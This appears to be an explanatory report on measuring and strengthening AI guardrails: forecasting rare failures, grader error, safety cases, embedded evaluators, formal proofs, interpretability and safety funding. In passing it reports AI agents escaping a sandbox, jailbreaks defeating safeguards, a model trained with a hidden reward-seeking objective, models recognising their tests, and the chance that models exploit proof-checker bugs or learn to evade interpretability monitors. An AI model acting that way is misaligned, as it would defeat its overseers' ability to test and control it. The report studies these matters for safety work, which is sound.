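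A developer also needs to know about questions that nobody has asked yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the forbidden behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If *Q*(n) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

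log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − d × log n

The researchers fit the constants *c* and *d* to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend the line. For example, suppose *Q* is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for 100,000, even though the original test would probably have shown no failures.

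Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too many samples. Importance sampling requires fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues used it to predict the highest risk among thousands of reworded requests based on a smaller set.

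For a service with 100 million uses a day, a factor of ten can be the difference between 100 failures and 1,000. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues say they studied attackers who don't adapt. The method can therefore help predict how often a guardrail will fail when far more people ask similar questions, but not what someone will find by studying the guardrail.

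### Human testers and automated graders

Expert testers search for those attacks, but their time is expensive. At the pace of the red-teamers who tested Anthropic's newest classifiers, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work to make three million attempts. The rule of three also wouldn't apply to the results, since experts build each attempt on the last. Recording how long the testers take to succeed makes more sense.

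Cheaper automated testing can show experts where to look for weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests, the expert's attacks succeeded more often than random ones, but Timm and colleagues found that both kinds worked best against the same models in the same subjects (rank correlation 0.93). The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

Nobody can read millions of answers, so another model usually decides which ones are harmful. If the true failure rate is *r*, and the grader catches a share *s* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other answers, then

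reported failure rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

FAR.AI's grader missed about 24% of successful attacks. Suppose a grader with that miss rate also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, and the guardrail fails once in 10,000 answers. Among a million answers, the grader would flag 76 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 harmless answers, so the reported failure rate would be almost 11 times the true rate. People could remove the false alarms by checking every flagged answer, but they wouldn't see the 24 failures the grader missed.

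A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some. With this grader, bounding the failure rate at one in a million would take about 3.9 million trials instead of three million, assuming its misses are random. If it always overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, more trials won't reveal those failures. Misses can also hide a universal jailbreak, which in FAR.AI's tests had to work on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. An attack that worked on 90% would score only about 68% on average if the grader missed 24% of its successes.

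False alarms matter most when testers repeat a question many times. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one when it grades 10,000 harmless answers. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found with repeated sampling could therefore be grader error. Grader error can't explain all of the increase, because the same grader flagged no answers for most of the requests to Olmo.

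### Safety cases

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but can't reliably rule them out. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted them.

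Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through one for a hypothetical developer. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument connects the effort of getting past the safeguards to the expected harm:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered.
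2. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each of them obtains over time.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures.
4. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. The developer then adds the delay from steps 2 and 3.
5. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying these through gives the expected annual harm.
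6. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

In symbols, the expected harm in step 5 is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(t) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(t) describes how long people keep trying.

Suppose 50 people a year make an attempt, a success would cause $1 billion in damage, and nobody could succeed without the assistant. Without safeguards, anyone who persists for 20 days has a 10% chance of success, and 30% of people persist that long, so the expected harm is 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. If safeguards add 200 days and 2% of people persist for all 220, the expected harm drops to $100 million a year. If 6% persist, it drops to $300 million.

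Red-teamers can measure the 200 days, at least roughly. The weakest step is from effort to harm, because nobody has good data on how many people would try or what share would persist for 220 days. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for these numbers and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would burden developers with false alarms.

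The safety case must also stay valid after release, when someone might publish a universal jailbreak that removes the delay for everyone. The hypothetical developer keeps paying red-teamers to search for new attacks and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A fix that takes a month would be too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days. The argument also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that has become harder to support as models recognise more of their tests.

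Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished system is safe because they found no serious problems with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because the test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

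OpenAI has since moved some of this work to an earlier stage. In September 2026, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard. By November, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. This makes the safety cases harder to ignore, but the protection still depends on how demanding the approvers are. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include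 safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check a developer's argument only if they can see the evidence. Early in 2026, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which parts METR could publish. In June, OpenAI let METR test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

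After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had too much material to analyze themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Grader error can therefore affect investigations as well as benchmarks.

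In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
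| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will see much more than someone who can only send prompts to a finished model. METR can examine training records and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can say publicly how restrictions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

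But this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can ask to speak with others. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

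Restrictions on access also limit what an assessor can calculate. The rule of three requires a random sample, so if a company chooses which records to share, even a million records without a failure put no bound on the failure rate in the rest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI will decide on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results, which will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

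## Formal proof and inspection of a model's internals

Even an assessor with full access to a model can test only a sample of what it might do. To learn more than testing can show, researchers are trying to prove that a system will stay within stated limits (formal verification) and to work out what a model is computing (interpretability).

Supporters of formal proof compare AI with early bridge building. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want the same change for AI because testing can't cover every case. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

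### A proof for a vaccine fridge

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds as long as the world model is right.

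Suppose an AI system controls a vaccine fridge. Once a minute it reads the temperature and switches the compressor on or off, trying to use as little electricity as possible.

- World model: in one minute, the temperature rises by 0 to 0.2°C with the compressor off and falls by 0.1 to 0.5°C with it on.
- Specification: the temperature starts between 2°C and 8°C and never leaves that range.

The verifier needs only two facts about the AI system, which are that it always turns the compressor on above 7.8°C and always turns it off below 2.5°C. The proof then goes as follows:

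1. Above 7.8°C the compressor is on, so the temperature falls, but to no less than 7.3°C.
2. Below 2.5°C the compressor is off, so the temperature doesn't fall, and it stays below 2.7°C.
3. Anywhere in between, the system may do as it likes. The lowest possible result is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0°C and the highest is 7.8 + 0.2 = 8.0°C.
4. Every minute that starts in the permitted range therefore ends in it. The first minute starts in the range, so the temperature never leaves it.

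This proof covers every possible sequence of temperatures, however the AI system makes its decisions. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the two rules by overriding the system, so even a neural network that nobody understands could run the fridge. Engineers already use similar proofs for robots and drones.

The proof doesn't cover a door left open, which might warm the fridge by a degree a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if ε is one in a million per minute, that probability could be as low as about 59% over a year (525,600 minutes). The specification may also leave something out, since a vial touching the cooling coil could freeze while the sensor reads 3°C. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend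 watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear.

### What is missing for open-ended tasks

A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a much larger world model than the fridge does. Whether advice to stop taking a medicine does harm depends on the person's illness, their other medicines and what they do next. Nobody has a trusted mathematical model of all this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do and requiring safety for all of them, but for a chatbot that set would include misusing almost any answer.

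Writing the specification is just as difficult. People disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and a measurable substitute can stop working once a system optimises for it. For example, a rule that scores a chatbot by how few complaints users make would reward advice whose damage appears years later.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But that would show only that a machine could have an accurate model, and a safety proof needs one that people can check. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability. They also make the good point that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

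Formal proof is more promising where the dangerous action is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such guardrails would limit what someone could do with a chatbot's advice, without having to classify the advice as safe or harmful.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

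The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), running from 2024 to late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was a lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out plans for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write the world model and specification and then search for a proof. Further training would turn a powerful model into a network that was easier to verify.

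He hoped that a successful demonstration, perhaps in balancing an electricity grid, would persuade scientists and governments that powerful AI could be useful and provably safe. Since late 2025, ARIA has dropped or redirected much of this plan.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | A shared language and proof checker | Continues, with a wider scope and more money |
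| Machine learning | One organisation to develop the AI for the gatekeeper, later budgeted at £18 million | Cancelled, and the £18 million moved to the tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for power grids, clinical trials, supply chains and similar systems | Mainly verified software for cybersecurity, with a £20 million call for proposals |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first cancellation. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its funding. A dedicated machine-learning team seemed much less valuable as a result, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team.

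ARIA changed the programme's applications because, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that someone has put behind it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The revised plan, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, concentrates on making society more resilient.

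ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for a separate team to attack it, and one week to review the results. ARIA has not yet announced the winners.

The new programme mostly verifies software that AI helps to write, not the behaviour of AI agents. Verifying software could still strengthen guardrails. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in 2026 through previously unknown flaws in a package service, and proofs about such software could rule out whole classes of flaw. But ARIA is no longer testing the more ambitious part of the original idea on the scale it had planned.

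### AI has made proofs much cheaper

Proofs about software used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. But in a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a helicopter and other vehicles that used verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

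AI has made proofs easier to find. In 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Quanta Magazine reports that in September, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. That proof has also passed a check in Lean.

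A small program called a kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. This makes proof an unusually good task for a model that might cheat. The model could write a program that passes its tests by handling only the tested cases, but the kernel will reject a proof that leaves out any case.

The software around the proof checker must also be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition produced an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, was sound, and a standard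 command showed that this "proof" also relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. A developer who rewards models for accepted proofs would need to forbid proofs that rely on the compiler, since a model could learn to look for such bugs.

A compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean shows what proofs can and can't do. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a test that ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, an excellent result for this kind of software, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the data size listed in the file was enormous, and the agents had proved nothing about the code that reads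 that size.

### Why the specification is still a problem

A main theorem about that compression program is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made anything smaller would also satisfy this theorem. A proof establishes only what its specification states, so someone has to check that the specification describes the intended behavior.

This difficulty doesn't arise with Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians agreed centuries ago on what it states: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. People can check that short statement themselves and use the kernel to check the 13 million lines. The theorem also doesn't require a model of the physical world. A rule against harmful advice has neither advantage, and searching for proofs faster doesn't provide either.

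Even ordinary programming requests can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want every repeated number gone, leaving 1, 3, 4, and only the user knows which. Experts can also misjudge a written specification. Reviewers gave a strong rating to a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

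AI models can help write specifications, but in a May 2026 test they were noticeably worse at this than at writing code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 programming problems and asked for a formal statement of what a correct solution must do. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%, and the other leading models on 51–58%. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs, so a verifier could have certified a faulty program. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the researchers' tests caught. Newer models may well score higher, but these problems came with precise descriptions and many test cases, which a policy on harm doesn't have.

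A more promising method is to ask people about examples instead of formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which finds inputs for which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. This works when one person knows the answer, but many people have a say in what risk is acceptable. ARIA is also funding research on how groups with different preferences could agree on a specification.

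### Reading a model's computations

A specification could avoid defining harm by forbidding a chatbot from giving advice that it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues considered this approach, but it requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which interpretability researchers are still trying to develop.

They start with the model's activations. A single activation usually plays a part in representing several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little. A common tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of activations *a* as a sum of learned patterns:

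a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. The term *b* is the same for every text. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most *f* values are zero for any given text. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest and choose a description, such as "flattery". They can test that label by strengthening or weakening the feature and seeing whether the model becomes more or less flattering.

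This method has helped to find a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to do whatever it believed its training's scoring system would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The experiment shows that such access can help, but the successful teams had several tools, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success.

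Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method when researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*). A plain probe on the activations, similar to those in Anthropic's newer classifiers, was more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes that used the autoencoder's features. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. However, a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it suits known dangers such as weapons requests. An auditor looking for an objective that nobody has thought of needs a method that can find things without being told what to look for.

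### When a safety claim could rest on inspection

A safety claim usually requires showing that a model has no hidden objective. A search that finds none is evidence of this only if it would probably have found one had the model had one.

To estimate how often an inspection method misses hidden objectives, researchers can plant some in models and ask auditors to find them. If auditors found all of 30 independent planted objectives, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The estimate would apply to objectives that arise by accident in training only if they were as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established.

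The method would also have to account for nearly all of the computation that matters. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and a dangerous computation could be in the part it leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an attacker could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

Developers would also have to keep the inspection results out of training. If they penalised a model whenever a "deception" feature became active, the model might learn to deceive without activating it. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect.

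A complete enough explanation of a model's internals could be turned into a readable program, and a verifier could then prove properties of that program directly. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an alternative to building a separate world model, but they suspect it may be harder, just as a strategy for playing chess well is more complicated than the rules of chess.

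## What is spent on safety research and what has been proposed

Work on proofs, interpretability and better classifiers draws on the same limited supply of money, researchers and chips. Charities, governments and AI companies publish some figures on what they put into AI safety, but these figures cover different things, and none of the main ones lists research on guardrails separately.

### Philanthropy and governments

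Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave an estimated $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants, averaging about $1.8 million.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
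| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

These add up to about $535 million in 2025 and $1.75 billion in 2026, but the 2026 total is much less certain. Longview's figure, for example, assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Longview mostly advises other donors, so some of its money may also be counted in another funder's total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, but how much of that will go to AI safety is a guess.

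The totals also include a lot besides technical research. Coefficient's figure covers only its public grants from two funds, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general. AI safety grants also pay for policy work and for courses that train new researchers. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as model safety.

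Government programmes are smaller, though some are easier to match to a research problem. The UK's Alignment Project, which AISI runs, has £27 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. That is the whole fund, not an annual budget, and it is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is about twice as large, but much of it now goes to verified software for cybersecurity.

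### What the companies spend

AI companies employ many of the people who build guardrails and own most of the chips for testing them on the strongest models, but they rarely say how much they spend on this work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and gave Anthropic's own figures as an example. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

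Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Compute also doesn't measure all of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on human experts than on chips. For example, a red-teamer who spends a week devising one jailbreak may use very little compute.

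*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed before its initial public offering, which lists compute and infrastructure expenses of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. If research took between half and three-quarters of that, 6% of the research compute would have cost roughly $170–250 million for the quarter. At that rate, Anthropic alone would spend more on safety compute in a year, excluding researchers' pay, than Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025.

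This estimate could be far off, because it applies one week's percentage to a whole quarter and relies on a guess about the share for research. The percentage is also based on best-effort labels. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it doesn't yet keep the accounts that an auditor would need to check a safety share. A share of research compute also leaves out the cost of running classifiers and monitors for customers.

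### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI publicly promised the effort a fixed amount of compute: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that amount, citing about six people familiar with its work. The team received a much smaller share of computing power in quarterly budgets, and OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power prevented more ambitious work.

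Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike's statement supports part of their account. Five sources said the trouble got worse after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, a job Altman soon regained. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

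The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promised compute was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it wouldn't grow with the company. OpenAI could say it had kept its promise if it gave the team 5% of the 2023 amount each year. But if its total compute doubled annually, the company would have eight times as much by the fourth year, and the team's share would be about 0.6%.

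In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

### One-third of research budgets

The best-known target comes from the 2024 paper in which Bengio and colleagues called for safety cases. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

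They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They also argue that the technical problems are unlikely to go away as models improve, and that developers can't solve them just by training bigger models. If safety needs its own research and has had little of it, more work could reduce the risk. Because the possible harm is enormous, they want safety funding comparable to funding for capabilities research.

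This is a good case for spending much more than 1–3%, but not for one-third specifically. The paper doesn't estimate what each research problem would cost or compare the benefits of spending a fifth, a third or a half. One-third is best read as a judgement about priorities. It would still leave capability research with up to twice as much money as safety.

The proposal also covers research problems beyond guardrails. In addition to robustness, oversight and interpretability, it lists reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A company could therefore meet the target without spending a third of its budget on preventing forbidden outputs and actions. The paper suggests that governments use prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a solution if someone develops it) in addition to ordinary grants.

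### Weighing safety against consumption

Economists ask what society should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. Charles Jones did this in a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce AI risk, which Gan places among models of economic growth that trade safety against consumption. Money spent on safety can't be spent on something else, so spending should rise until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

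Suppose a disaster would cost $50 trillion, and the first $10 billion of research would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is $50 billion, so the research is worth its cost. If a second $10 billion would cut the probability by only 0.01 points, the expected benefit is $5 billion, and the money would do more good elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they show that such a model needs estimates of how bad the disaster would be, how likely it is, and how quickly the returns to research diminish.

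An answer of this kind gives an amount for society as a whole but doesn't specify who should pay. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund the research.

### Minimum shares of compute

A rule on how AI companies use their compute would put the burden of safety research directly on them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded the following week with several ways to pace development within the United States. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research.

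Capability research would get at most the remaining 5%. The high minimum for customers is meant to slow development while letting companies keep earning money. The minimum for safety would ensure that some of the chips freed from capability research are used to study and manage the risks. The organisation offers both minimums as examples and does not calculate them from an estimate of what safety research needs.

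The proposal would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from capability research. At that level, little harm would follow even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government could raise the minimum to 25% once the rule seemed to be producing safety research without advancing capabilities too much. For a pilot, the organisation suggests 5–20%.

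Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from this research. A company that used its safety allocation to make models more capable would pay for all the compute and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. But a company that has to publish its code may avoid testing safety methods on its best models, which would make the research less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve others. Companies could also donate the allocated compute to outside nonprofits.

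It also argues that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are relatively weak, although slowing down matters more later, when models are more dangerous and could also help with safety research. It favors eventually limiting each company's total risk instead, but this requires assessors who can estimate that risk competently and resist pressure from the companies.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional rule. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move resources to safety research or wider use of existing AI. This avoids slowing research that may turn out to be harmless, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

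### Who should give up the compute

More compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare these two sources. It describes one AI company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

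The model works as follows:

1. Capability research advances with the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share cuts the pace to about 71% and delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months.
2. Safety research builds up knowledge. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*, so the speed of learning relative to the start is ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%). Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
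3. At every moment there is some danger of permanently losing control of AI. One part of it depends on how long the company spends at each level of capability, and another on how much capability it adds. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.
4. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).
5. The value of the service to customers grows with the square root of their compute and with the quality of the models.

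A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the probability of catastrophe, while limiting how much service customers lose and how far development can fall behind schedule. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. If all the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share at a constant rate, that share falls from 45% to 35.2% and the safety share rises to 14.8%. The loss is 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5%.

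Taking compute from capability research slows development, while taking it from customers does not. The slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also prolongs the exposure to danger. In the main case, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, and a percentage point of compute taken from research cuts the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers. But taking compute from research also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up once it reaches its goal.

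How much the wait costs depends on whether customers could use those chips. These are the effects of moving one more percentage point into safety after the safety share has reached 14.8%:

| Source of the extra point | Loss of service (index units) | Cut in hazard | Cut per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
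| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

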